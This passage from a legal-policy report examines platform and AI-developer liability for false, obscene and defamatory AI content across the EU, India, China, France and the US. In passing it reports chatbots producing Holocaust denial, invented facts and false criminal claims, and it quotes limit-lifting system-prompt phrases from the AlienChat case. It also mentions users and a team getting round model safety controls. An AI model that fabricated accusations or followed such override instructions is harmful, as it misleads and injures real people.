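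In the EU, a platform that learns of an illegal post must remove it promptly to keep its protection from civil and criminal liability. Under the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, anyone can notify a platform of an illegal post. The notice counts as knowledge only if a careful company could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the post breaks the law. A company that removes a post must give the user its reasons, and most platforms must also handle an appeal. Governments may not require platforms to monitor everything in advance.

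The act does not make falsehood illegal, so a complaint has to rest on some other law. Someone who reported the fake flood video in France would have to rely on the French offence of false disaster reports, and a moderator would have to decide whether the clip was likely to bring out rescuers. That is hard to judge from a notice, so the platform could probably leave the video up without becoming liable.

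In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice limited this protection in a case that resembled Zeran's. A user of a Romanian classified-ads site had posted a fake advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The company removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it. The court held that data protection law required the company to check, before publishing sensitive personal data, that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's consent. Its protection as a host did not exempt it from that duty. If judges apply the ruling to social networks, platforms may have to screen some deepfakes of real people before anyone complains.

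Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks, including risks to elections and public security. They must repeat the assessment every year and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but it has to show that their precautions were inadequate, and the fact that a false post got past those precautions is not enough to prove that.

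### The Commission's cases against X

The Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023, two months after Hamas's attack on Israel, when violent and misleading images were spreading on the platform. It fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, in the first decision of its kind under the act, according to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The fine had three parts:

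- €45 million for the blue checkmark, which X sold to users without confirming who they were;
- €35 million for a public database of advertisements that was too unreliable for researchers to use;
- €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

None of the three breaches behind the first DSA fine concerned a particular post. UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from Poland's communications regulator, explains that platforms do not have to verify their users but may not mislead people about whether they have. The breaches are indirectly connected with misinformation, because a checkmark makes an impostor more believable and researchers who cannot see the data will miss campaigns like Doppelgänger.

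The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the fine an attack on the American people, and other American officials called it censorship. The censorship criticism fits these breaches poorly, because X could have fixed all of them without deleting any content. It is more relevant to the part of the 2023 case that the Commission left open, which concerns whether X does enough against illegal content and manipulation.

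X had 60 working days to explain what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to fix the other two problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X challenged the fine at the EU's General Court in February 2026.

In January 2026 the Commission opened another case against X, over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the platform. Users had been using Grok to digitally undress women and children in photographs. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks before introducing these functions in the EU. It also widened the 2023 case to cover X's plan to let a Grok-based system choose which posts people see. Both cases concern whether X took adequate precautions, whereas the criminal investigation of X and xAI in Paris concerns possible offences under French law.

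Of the Commission's cases, the one against TikTok comes closest to addressing election falsehoods. The Commission opened it in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote over suspected online manipulation. It is investigating TikTok's recommendation system and its handling of political advertising, not whether any video was true.

### Section 79 in India

In India, section 79 of the Information Technology Act of 2000 protects a platform from liability for a user's post if the platform does not start the transmission, choose the recipients or alter the content, and if it follows the government's rules on diligence. The platform loses this protection if it helps the user break the law, or if it learns of an unlawful post and does not remove it quickly.

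The Supreme Court narrowed that last condition in 2015, in the judgment that struck down section 66A. The platform must receive a court order or an official notification, and a complaint from a member of the public is not enough. The order or notification starts the three-hour deadline for removal set by the February 2026 rules. Under the same rules, platforms do not lose their protection by removing AI material.

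A platform without protection is not automatically guilty. Prosecutors must still prove every element of an offence, as they would against a user.

### The Hyderabad case

On 29 July 2026 T Saikiran Goud, a social media organiser for the BJP in Telangana, told police in Hyderabad that he had found about 20 objectionable posts about Prime Minister Narendra Modi on Facebook and Instagram. He asked for strict action against Meta for "allowing these types of morphed reels", according to the first information report quoted in South First's *Hyderabad Cyber Crime DCP who booked case against Meta India chief* (2026). The posts had spread during student protests over a leaked medical entrance exam.

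A second BJP supporter, the businessman S Aravind Reddy, complained about AI-generated images and videos of Modi with US President Donald Trump and a former Indian minister. Reddy called them obscene and misleading.

Police had registered two FIRs by 30 July and named Arun Srinivas, Meta's head in India, alongside the unknown people who ran the accounts. The Week (2026) reported that the cases were also against Meta India. According to Telangana Today's *Hyderabad Cyber Crime registers cases over alleged derogatory social media posts* (2026), a cybercrime official said the cases concerned both the people who posted and how the platforms "allowed it".

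Singh (2026) reports in *Meta India head named in FIR over posts targeting PM* that the FIRs cite four offences. Each carries up to three years in prison for a first conviction.

| Provision | What it punishes | Difficulty in using it against Srinivas |
|---|---|---|
| IT Act, section 66C | Dishonest use of another person's identifying features | Only the people who made the videos used Modi's likeness |
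| IT Act, section 67 | Publishing or transmitting obscene material | He can argue that he knew nothing of the posts or took proper care |
| Criminal code, section 353(2) | False information that promotes hatred between groups | Mocking a politician does not obviously set one group against another |
| Criminal code, section 336(4) | Forging an electronic record to harm a reputation | Hosting a forgery is not making one |

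Section 67 is the most promising for a prosecutor because the IT Act presumes that the people running a company share its guilt, unless they prove ignorance or due diligence. The criminal code contains no such general rule, so prosecutors would need evidence that Srinivas himself took part and did so intentionally. The Telangana High Court has made this harder. Live Law reports that it ended a case against two people accused of circulating fake news, because merely forwarding content without the required intent is not an offence under section 353. The same reasoning should protect an executive, who, unlike someone forwarding a post, may never have seen it.

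An older case suggests another defence. In 2004 police arrested Avnish Bajaj, who ran the auction site Baazee.com, because a user had offered an obscene clip for sale there. The Supreme Court ended the case in 2012 because prosecutors had not also charged the company. Prosecutors in Hyderabad would therefore be wise to charge Meta's American parent company too, since it controls the platforms and the Indian subsidiary does not.

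Police also wanted to know whether Meta's safeguards were adequate. Nair (2026), in *PM Modi AI Deepfake Row*, reports that they had summoned Meta's representatives a few days earlier to explain how the company detects AI-generated scams and fake advertisements. Poor detection is not itself a crime, but Meta could lose its protection if it breached the 2026 rules, and Srinivas's claim of due diligence would be weaker. However, a regulator with engineers and access to Meta's data could judge the company's detection far better than a city police unit.

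Meta's protection depends more on whether it ignored an official notice. Singh reports that police sent Meta notices about the flagged links, and that all the links were inactive by the evening of 30 July, about a day after the complaints. Police have not published when Meta received the notices, so it is unclear whether Meta missed the three-hour deadline. It is also unclear whether the users deleted some of the posts themselves.

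### What happened afterwards

Meta said it was in touch with the authorities and "cooperating with them to resolve the matter", according to Manifest Media's *Meta responds to FIR against India head Arun Srinivas* (2026).

On 31 July the Telangana government removed the police officer in charge, V. Aravind Babu, as head of Hyderabad's cybercrime police and told him to report to state headquarters. The state's governing party, Congress, had supported the student protests. The Siasat Daily's *Hyderabad DCP shifted over Meta India cases after BJP pressure* (2026) cites police sources who said the chief minister's office was considerably displeased, though The Week notes that the government did not officially link the removal to the FIRs. The BJP's state leader said that the officer had only followed the law, according to Prokerala's *Hyderabad DCP relieved of duties after FIR against Meta India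 head* (2026).

Srinivas still faced the case on 6 August, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Apologises To India For Restricting PM Modi's Post* (2026). Since then there have been no public reports of an arrest, a charge sheet or a decision to close the case.

Earlier cases against executives ended quickly. In February 2021 police in Varanasi named Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in an FIR over a YouTube video about Modi, but soon dropped his name. That July the Karnataka High Court quashed a police summons to Manish Maheshwari, then Twitter's head in India, in a case over allegedly misleading posts about an assault. The judge found no evidence that Maheshwari controlled what users posted.

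The Hyderabad case is also vulnerable because of how quickly police registered it. In a case about posts criticising Telangana's chief minister, the state's High Court ruled that "mere political criticism, however harsh, cannot attract criminal sanction", according to The News Minute's *Telangana HC quashes cases on BRS worker*. The court told police to make preliminary inquiries before registering such cases. In Hyderabad, police had registered both cases within about a day.

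### The Kerala case against X

In March 2026, police in Kerala opened a case against X Corp itself over an AI-generated video that a user had posted shortly before a state election. The 77-second video showed Modi and India's chief election commissioner. It referred to a real incident in which the Election Commission sent parties a letter bearing the BJP's seal and blamed a clerical error. Police gave X three hours to remove the video, and X refused, according to Kerala Kaumudi. They then opened the case without waiting for a member of the public to complain.

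Telangana Today's *Kerala Police registers case against X over AI video* (2026) reports that the video was still online the next day. X had therefore probably lost its protection, if the order was lawful. But the suspected offences include forgery and undue influence at an election, and refusing to delete a video does not prove that X intended either. X could also argue that the video was satire about a real event. It is unclear whether the case has gone further.

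### China: a duty to look

Chinese platforms must check users' identities at registration and look for prohibited content without waiting for a notice. If they find a false report of a disaster, they must stop it from spreading, keep a record and report it to the authorities. Since September 2025 they must also check uploads for signs of AI generation and label those that show them.

The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, can summon a platform's managers, order changes, suspend features or impose a fine. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the maximum fine for failing to stop prohibited content used to be 500,000 yuan. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised it to 2 million yuan in serious cases and 10 million (about $1.5 million) if the consequences are especially serious. Responsible managers can be fined up to 1 million yuan each.

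The regulator has used these powers to police user content in general. In 2017 its local offices imposed the maximum fine on the companies behind WeChat, Weibo and Baidu's discussion forums for failing to deal with material that included rumours. Between January and November 2021 the regulator penalised Weibo 44 times, with fines totalling 14.3 million yuan.

Fines on a platform specifically for false or unlabelled AI content are much harder to find. The regulator's February 2026 campaign targeted 13,421 accounts, and police notices about AI rumours hardly ever mention a penalty for the platform that carried them. One likely reason is that platforms cooperate before a fine becomes necessary. The regulator also settles many matters in meetings with managers and does not have to publish the result.

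China is unusual in having a crime written for platforms. Article 286-1 of the Criminal Law applies to a service provider that neglects its legal duties and ignores an order to correct this, with the result that illegal information spreads widely. The legislature added it in 2015, together with the offence of spreading false disaster reports. Under a 2019 judicial interpretation, the thresholds for wide spread include 200 illegal videos or 50,000 clicks. Managers face up to three years in prison, and the company a fine. A large platform would reach 50,000 clicks in minutes, but it can avoid prosecution by obeying the correction order.

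### Who carries the cost

| Place | What exposes a platform | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Taking part in a federal crime | Prosecution, which is very unlikely over a falsehood |
| European Union | Ignoring a notice of a clearly illegal post, or taking too few precautions | Liability under national law, or a fine of up to 6% of turnover |
| India | Ignoring an official order, or neglecting the rules on diligence | Loss of protection, and police cases that may name its staff |
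| China | Failing to find, label, remove or report a falsehood | A fine of up to 10 million yuan, suspension, or prosecution if it disobeys an order |

China shifts the most work to platforms, but users don't benefit because police still detain them. In the United States, people injured by a falsehood bear most of the harm themselves unless they can find the author and win in court. An EU fine does not compensate the people harmed, though it may lead a company to build better systems. India's approach is the least predictable because the legal risk can fall on a local manager who controls neither the posts nor the software.

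The main argument against shifting the burden to platforms comes from Zeran's case. A platform that risks a fine or an arrest by leaving a post up, and loses almost nothing by deleting it, will delete too much. After Delhi Police sent it takedown notices, Meta blocked access in India to two AI-generated videos of Modi with the industrialist Gautam Adani, which the Congress party had posted, according to Madhyamam's *Meta restricts access to AI videos of PM Modi posted by Congress*. Meta said the content did not break its own rules and that it had acted only to comply with Indian law, NewsX reports. The police had cited section 66C, the identity offence that also appears in the Hyderabad FIRs.

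Official orders also affect ordinary journalism. Reporters Without Borders' *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram* describes how Meta blocked a two-minute news report about a planned Google data centre in Andhra Pradesh four days after publication. The order came from the Indian government or police.

X has argued in court that officials use section 79 of the IT Act to avoid the stricter procedure for blocking content under section 69A, and so threaten platforms' protection from liability, according to Supreme Today's *Freedom of Speech and Intermediary Liability*. The Karnataka High Court dismissed the challenge in September 2025.

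Platforms also block content by mistake, without any order to do so. In July 2026, days before the Hyderabad FIRs, Facebook briefly blocked a video that Modi had addressed to young Indians. The IT ministry summoned Meta's executives, and Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, apologised to the minister for an operational error (Manifest Media, *Meta apologises over temporary restriction on PM Modi's post*). Within about a week, Indian authorities had pursued Meta for blocking one video of the prime minister and for leaving others up.

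Supporters of platform liability can argue that a wrongly deleted video can be restored the next day, but this is true only if the user can contest the removal. EU users have a right to be told why their content was removed and to appeal, and they can take the dispute to an independent body without going to court. The Congress party could also appeal to Meta, but Meta had already agreed that the videos broke none of its rules, so the party's dispute was with the police.

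## Proceedings against model developers and sellers of AI tools

On 17 November 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted Holocaust denial in French in reply to a user of X. The post described the gas chambers at Auschwitz as rooms for disinfection against typhus, with ventilation better suited to this purpose than to mass executions. Two days later it was still online and had a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*, a report from the news agency AFP published by Justice Info. Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing criminal investigation of X and announced that they would analyse how the AI works.

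In most criminal cases over AI-generated falsehoods, a user thought of the falsehood and used an AI tool to produce it. Paris prosecutors are pursuing the companies that run an AI system, and the people who managed those companies, over a false claim that originated with the system rather than a user.

### The Paris investigation

The investigation began with a different suspicion, that someone was using X's algorithm for foreign interference. A member of parliament and a senior official reported this to the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office on 12 January 2025 (Parquet de Paris, 2025). *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) identifies the member of parliament as Eric Bothorel, of President Emmanuel Macron's party, who complained about Musk's personal interventions in running X.

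Two French campaign groups, the Human Rights League (LDH) and SOS Racisme, filed a complaint over the Auschwitz post. They argued that the post was predictable because X's algorithms favour hateful posts and conspiracy theories. According to the groups' joint statement, LDH's *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), a user had asked Grok in July 2025 which twentieth-century figure would best deal with anti-white hatred, and Grok named Adolf Hitler.

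On 3 February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris offices. Prosecutors also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. The Parquet de Paris (2026) said the aim at that stage was to bring X into line with French law. Neither attended. On 6 May prosecutors opened a judicial investigation and asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and X AI) under *mise en examen*, or to issue a warrant with the same effect if they failed to appear again.

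The prosecutor's press release, from the Parquet de Paris (2026), lists nine suspected offences:

- complicity in possessing child abuse images, and in distributing them as an organised group;
- spreading sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent;
- four offences concerning data, namely unlawful collection, processing without proper security, fraudulent extraction and breach of the secrecy of correspondence;
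- falsifying the operation of a data-processing system, which covers the alleged manipulation of the algorithm;
- running an online platform to enable illegal transactions;
- denial of crimes against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok.

Disinformation is not on the list, although some press reports, such as Davies's *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France*, included it. Holocaust denial is much easier to prove than France's offence of publishing false news, because prosecutors need not prove the history again or show that the denial disturbed anyone. Denial carries up to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether French prosecutors could act over an ordinary fabrication, such as a chatbot's false report of a collapsed bridge.

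### Whose intent, and whose words

French law requires intent for most offences of this seriousness. A chatbot is not a legal person and cannot form intent, so prosecutors must identify a human being who had it.

The case against the user who asked the question is weak unless the prompt invited denial. The case against whoever trained Grok or wrote its instructions is stronger, but prosecutors would need evidence such as an instruction to dispute the facts of the Holocaust. The Hitler reply in July could help to show that xAI knew its model produced Nazi apologetics, but French criminal law generally distinguishes between foreseeing a result and wanting it. The most promising evidence concerns the two days after publication, when complaints and press coverage made the post hard for X's staff to miss. The Grok account later posted that the reply was wrong and had been deleted.

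A 1982 law also sets a special rule for offences committed by publishing. Responsibility for an online message falls first on the publication's director, if somebody settled the message's content before it reached the public. Otherwise it falls on the author, and if the author can't be pursued, on the producer, whom courts have understood as the person who took the initiative to create the service. Nobody at X reviews Grok's replies in advance, and their immediate author is a program, so the producer seems the best fit.

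The same law excludes companies from criminal liability for offences that follow this order, so the three companies have a strong argument against the denial count. Yaccarino has a simpler argument, because she left X four months before the post. The prosecutors have not published any evidence that Musk played a personal role in Grok's answer. Their press release does not divide the nine offences among the five suspects, so they may not intend to pursue every suspect for every offence.

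Complicity is difficult to apply to the Auschwitz reply, because an accomplice knowingly helps somebody else to commit an offence. It fits the child abuse images, which users posted, but if the reply has no human author, X's managers had nobody to help commit that offence. In February the prosecutors listed the offence without mentioning Grok, and in May they added the word "facilitated". That could mean that a person used Grok as an instrument, but the press release does not make this clear.

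It is also unclear whether X is protected as a host for Grok's replies, because that protection covers only material that somebody else supplies. X could claim that it merely hosted a post by xAI, but the two companies had merged under one holding company in March 2025 and X had built Grok into its own service. A court could therefore deny protection for Grok's replies without changing the rules for ordinary users' posts.

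Some French magistrates may want to go further. Godard (2026), in *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X*, repeats press reports that several are considering whether to treat X as co-author of what its users publish, which might eventually lead to the platform being blocked in France. This would break with the principle that protects hosts as long as they play no active part in selecting content, but it would fit a trend. The lawyer Wery (2026), in *Le point sur … la responsabilité de l’hébergeur*, finds that courts are becoming stricter about whether platforms count as hosts at all, and in December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice limited hosts' protection where sensitive personal data is involved. But losing host status would only remove a defence, as in India.

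X denies the allegations. In July 2025 it called the investigation "politically motivated" and accused prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech. After the search it described the allegations as "baseless", according to Hendrix, and Musk called the raid a political attack. The free-speech argument is weakest for the Auschwitz post, because the European Court of Human Rights does not protect Holocaust denial. It is stronger against a demand to inspect X's recommendation algorithm. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, rejected any free-speech defence for chatbots after Grok insulted Polish politicians, telling a radio station that "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," as Index on Censorship (2025) reports. That goes too far, because a company can express itself through software and readers have an interest in what they are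 allowed to read.

In March 2026 the prosecutors also alerted the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. According to Davies, they suggested that somebody might have orchestrated the controversy over Grok's sexual deepfakes to raise the value of X and xAI. Proving this would establish intent behind the deepfakes, but not behind the Holocaust denial.

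The judges are not publicly known to have placed anyone under *mise en examen*. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that at the end of August 2026 Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section, was still calling for it in a book due out that September. Brousse also led the investigation in which French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, in 2024. The defence could complain that she is publishing a book about an open case, although the judges now decide whether to place anyone under *mise en examen*.

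### Tool sellers in China

Chinese police have not acted against large developers when a chatbot generates a false story, as in the Doubao case. Courts have treated sellers of tools built for a dubious purpose more harshly.

In a Hangzhou case, two companies jointly ran an AI writing tool as a website, an app and a mini-program inside WeChat. With one click, users could generate a post of several hundred words that read like a personal recommendation on a particular social media platform. The tool's menus used names associated with that platform and offered copy "in line with the platform's tone", according to the Hangzhou government. The platform requires users to share real experiences. Its operator sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition.

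The court held that the law protects the platform's collection of authentic posts as a competitive interest, and that the companies had failed in their duty of care in both how they ran the tool and what it was for. It ordered them to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,700). They also had to stop the service, according to the OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026). The OECD calls the payment a fine in its headline, but it was compensation to a business, and the consumers misled by the fake reviews received nothing.

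Courts have imprisoned developers over obscenity. In May 2023 two developers in Shanghai launched AlienChat, an emotional companionship app, and connected it to language models from abroad without the required security assessment. They wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it included the phrases "explicit sexual content is allowed" and "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". By April 2024, when police arrested them, the app had 116,000 registered users and had earned more than 3 million yuan in membership fees.

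The trial court found obscene material in the chats of 141 of the 150 paying users it sampled. It sentenced the developers to four years and to a year and a half in prison. Prosecutors had charged them with disseminating obscene material, but the court convicted them of producing it. It reasoned that an AI service provider bears a producer's responsibility for what the service generates, and that the system prompts showed intent. OECD's *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* reports that the court also convicted a user.

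The developers appealed, arguing that they had only wanted livelier and more emotional conversations. In January 2026 the appeal court adjourned the case to hear expert opinions. The defence wants an experiment to test whether the same prompts always lead to pornography. If they don't, part of the responsibility may lie with the underlying model or with users who steered the chats.

A court in Zhejiang sentenced six people in the case of a former game programmer surnamed Zheng, according to the OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI*. Zheng's team had altered a model to get round its safety controls and sold obscene pictures and videos.

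Chinese courts appear to hold people liable for a tool's output if they deliberately built, instructed or altered it to produce unlawful material. The developer of a general-purpose model does not seem to be liable for each bad output if it took the usual precautions. This is an inference from a few cases, which do not bind other Chinese courts, and the AlienChat appeal could weaken it.

It is unclear how far the rule would apply to a seller whose system prompt tells a model to invent disasters. The prompt would be strong evidence of intent, but the offence of spreading false disaster information requires serious disruption of social order, whereas courts can establish an obscenity offence by counting items. Prosecutors could instead charge the seller with assisting cybercrime, which carries up to three years in prison. That offence normally requires the customer to have committed a crime,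 and most people who post AI-made rumours in China receive only an administrative penalty. A seller with a thousand customers who each spread one small rumour might therefore avoid criminal liability.

### Civil claims over invented facts

Because carelessness can be enough for civil liability, courts have had to decide how careful a developer must be.

*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first American defamation suit over a false claim generated by a chatbot to reach a judgment. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. According to the summary, the group accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money, but Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon established that the claim was false and never published it.

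In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several grounds. She found that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the document and might make mistakes. She also found that Walters had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to invent things was careless, but Cason answered that this standard would make developers liable for every error, however hard they tried to prevent it. Walters also had not shown that OpenAI knew the summary was false or was reckless about its truth, as a public figure must. He admitted that he had lost no money.

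Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI summary above its search results stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River alleges that customers cancelled contracts as a result. In October 2025, Robby Starbuck, who had settled with Meta, sued Google for at least $15 million over invented accusations of sexual assault. Google replied that Starbuck had misused developer tools to provoke the errors and could not name anyone who had been misled. Terms of use may keep other plaintiffs out of court. Jeffery Battle, whom Microsoft's Bing had confused with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name, had to take his claim to private arbitration because he had accepted Microsoft's terms.

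China's first judgment of this kind also favoured the developer. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the claim, generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. It held that software cannot make a legally binding promise, either for itself or for the company. It also refused to treat the chatbot as a product, because product liability does not depend on fault and would burden developers too heavily. The court then set out three duties, as CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations* (2026) explains:

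- to screen strictly for content that the law prohibits;
- to warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings where their safety or property is at stake;
- to use the industry's normal methods for improving accuracy.

The company had displayed warnings in several places and had taken normal technical steps, such as having the model look up sources before answering. Liang had also shown no loss.

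The strict duty could matter a great deal for misinformation. The law professor Cheng Xiao, whose comment appears in Song and Wu (2026), *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, reads it as a duty to achieve a result, so a developer is at fault as soon as its model generates prohibited content. A plaintiff could argue that an invented disaster, unlike an invented campus, is the "false and harmful" information that China's rules on generative AI prohibit. The court did not say what separates ordinary errors from prohibited content.

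Six months later, the developer Baidu lost a case over its AI's answers about Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing. In September 2024, Li found that the answers described him as having been sentenced to three years in prison, next to a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. He complained by lawyer's letter and telephone hotline, but the claim never fully disappeared, according to Legal Daily. Baidu argued that such errors are unforeseeable and that the law should treat technology as neutral.

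The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court rejected both arguments. Baidu had gathered and processed the information itself and displayed it publicly, so the court treated it as the producer and publisher of the answer, with a higher duty to check, according to Workers' Daily's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026). Li had asked for 150,000 yuan in lost earnings, as well as damages for distress and an apology on Baidu's home page for eight months. He received a written apology but no compensation, which the court refused because of the technology's early stage and Baidu's attempts to put things right.

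The same month, a Munich court ruled against Google over summaries that falsely connected two local publishers with scams. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the court held that such a summary does more than display or link to search results and is Google's own content. Google had not corrected the error after the publishers sent a formal demand earlier in the year, according to ASIS's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026). The ruling is a temporary injunction, so a full trial could still change the result.

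| Case | Where the falsehood appeared | Test the court applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia, 2025 | Private chat | Would a reader believe it, and was the developer careless? | Claim failed |
| Liang, Hangzhou, 2025 | Private chat | Had the developer given warnings and used normal methods? | Claim failed |
| Li v. Baidu, Nanjing, 2026 | Public search page | Had the publisher of the answer checked it properly? | Written apology, no money |
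| Two publishers v. Google, Munich, 2026 | Public search page | Was the summary Google's own content? | Temporary ban on repeating it |

In each of the two cases that developers won, a chatbot gave a wrong answer to one person, who quickly saw the mistake. In the two cases they lost, the developers showed the answer to anyone who searched for a name and left it up after complaints. Warnings to users persuaded the judges in Georgia and Hangzhou, but a warning does little to protect a lawyer whose potential clients wrongly believe he has been in prison.

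Even the successful plaintiffs won no money, so the cases put little financial pressure on developers. Chinese users who publish false claims generated by a chatbot have paid more. A court in Hangzhou's Binjiang district ordered a blogger to pay 30,000 yuan for an AI-written article that presented an unrelated business as a well-known company's subsidiary, according to Workers' Daily. In the case about the dead livestreaming host, the Beijing Internet Court held the user liable even though a screen recording showed that the AI had searched several articles before writing the script.

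### The user or the safeguards

In July 2026 xAI sued a user it accuses of getting round Grok's safeguards to generate sexual images of minors, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). Developers usually respond to misuse by closing the account, as ElevenLabs did after the Biden robocalls. The lawsuit also puts on record a version of events in which xAI is a neutral supplier whose tool somebody abused, which would help the company if victims sued it later, according to *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu* on Developpez.com.

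Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexual images of her that Grok had generated. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* discusses the suit as a test of design-defect liability, under which a manufacturer is liable for a product that is dangerous because of how it was designed. Under that theory, a user's bad intentions do not excuse the company if it could have foreseen them and a safer design was available.

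On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon made a similar case in separate civil suits against X Corp and SpaceX, which had bought xAI that February. The states allege that the companies ignored the industry's safety standards and chose weak safeguards to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals. They cite internal safety instructions to assume good faith, and a note that "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily refer to a minor, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired report. They allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children, which could not act on 90% of them.

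Like the AlienChat case, these suits depend on evidence of the instructions given to the model. If the instructions told Grok to give users the benefit of the doubt, the defendant in xAI's suit had weaker safeguards to evade. But an instruction to assume good faith is very different from one that expressly allows explicit content, and xAI can argue that any useful model has to assume some good faith. Both positions can also be right, since a user who evades a weak safeguard is still responsible for the images.

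Section 230 may not protect the company, because its immunity does not automatically cover images that users make with X's own tools, the law professor Ari Waldman told Axios (*Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities*, 2026). If judges agree, the same reasoning would extend to false text and fake news footage. The rest of the states' argument would apply less easily to misinformation. Sexual images of children are illegal in every context, so a developer can block them all, but a flood video is lawful in a film and unlawful in a hoax, and the developer cannot know how it will be used when the model generates it.

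### Open-weight models

All these claims depend on a company that still runs the model. The company has logs that identify the user, it can close an account, and a court can order it to change its safeguards. None of this is possible with an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it to their own computer. Meta's licence forbids using its Llama models for disinformation, but CopyCop's operators in Russia run altered copies, and suing them for breach of contract would achieve nothing.

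Grok generated sexual deepfakes and published them instantly to a mass audience. According to Lawfare, experts had expected such deepfakes, too, to come mainly from open models and circulate in underground chats. Closed models are therefore not always safer, but their operators can at least be sued.

People other than the original developer may also face prosecution. Zheng's team in Zhejiang went to prison for altering a model, and by the same reasoning a person who retrained an open model to write fake news and sold that model would be a tool seller. Websites that distribute altered models are another possible target. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a Hangzhou court held an AI platform liable after its users created and shared small add-on models that reproduced Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The platform had not made the pictures, but it had failed to take reasonable precautions,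 and an appeal court upheld the ruling. That was a copyright case involving an easily recognised character. A site would find it much harder to recognise an add-on for false news, because it would look like one for any other kind of news.

Some argue that the original developer should still be liable for a model it has published. Otherwise, they say, the law rewards companies for giving up control, since a company can be sued over its model's failures only if it keeps the model on its own servers. The main objection is that making developers liable for whatever strangers do with a published model would end open releases, which researchers and small companies rely on.

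The objection seems stronger for false text. Any model that can write a short story can write a false report of a bridge collapse, so no test before release would separate safe models from dangerous ones. Liability makes more sense for narrower abilities, such as copying a real person's voice from a short sample, where a developer can limit what it publishes. For other abilities, police have to find the user without a developer's logs, and their best lead is usually the account that posted the content.

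## Counts of laws and cases, and studies of their effects

By the end of 2023, 102 of the 193 UN member states had passed a law on false information online, up from 37 in 2016. Chesterman (2025), in *Lawful but Awful*, counted 151 such laws passed since 1995, more than three times the 45 that existed in 2016.

### How the laws were counted

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and three law students started from existing collections, such as a list by the American journalism institute Poynter. Each student then searched Google for every country in one region of the world, combining the country's name with "law" and either "disinformation", "misinformation" or "fake news". Chesterman spot-checked the results.

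The count covers only national laws, so it omits Minnesota's deepfake offence and the EU's Digital Services Act. It also omits general laws on subjects such as defamation, and any law from before 1995, including France's Press Law of 1881. The search terms were in English, and the count stops before Italy created its AI-specific offence.

Other choices make the total larger. The American entry from 1996 is Section 230, which protects platforms and imposes no penalties. The total also seems to include at least eight Covid-19 laws that governments later repealed. "More than half of the world's countries" therefore refers to countries that have legislated on the subject. The number where someone can go to prison for a false post could be higher or lower.

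Among laws that state a purpose, the most common is national security or counter-terrorism. The number of laws that mention public health tripled from 11 in 2019 to 33 in 2020. Most laws target people who create false content and people who share it knowingly. They rarely cover people who share it in good faith, and when they do, the penalties are often lighter.

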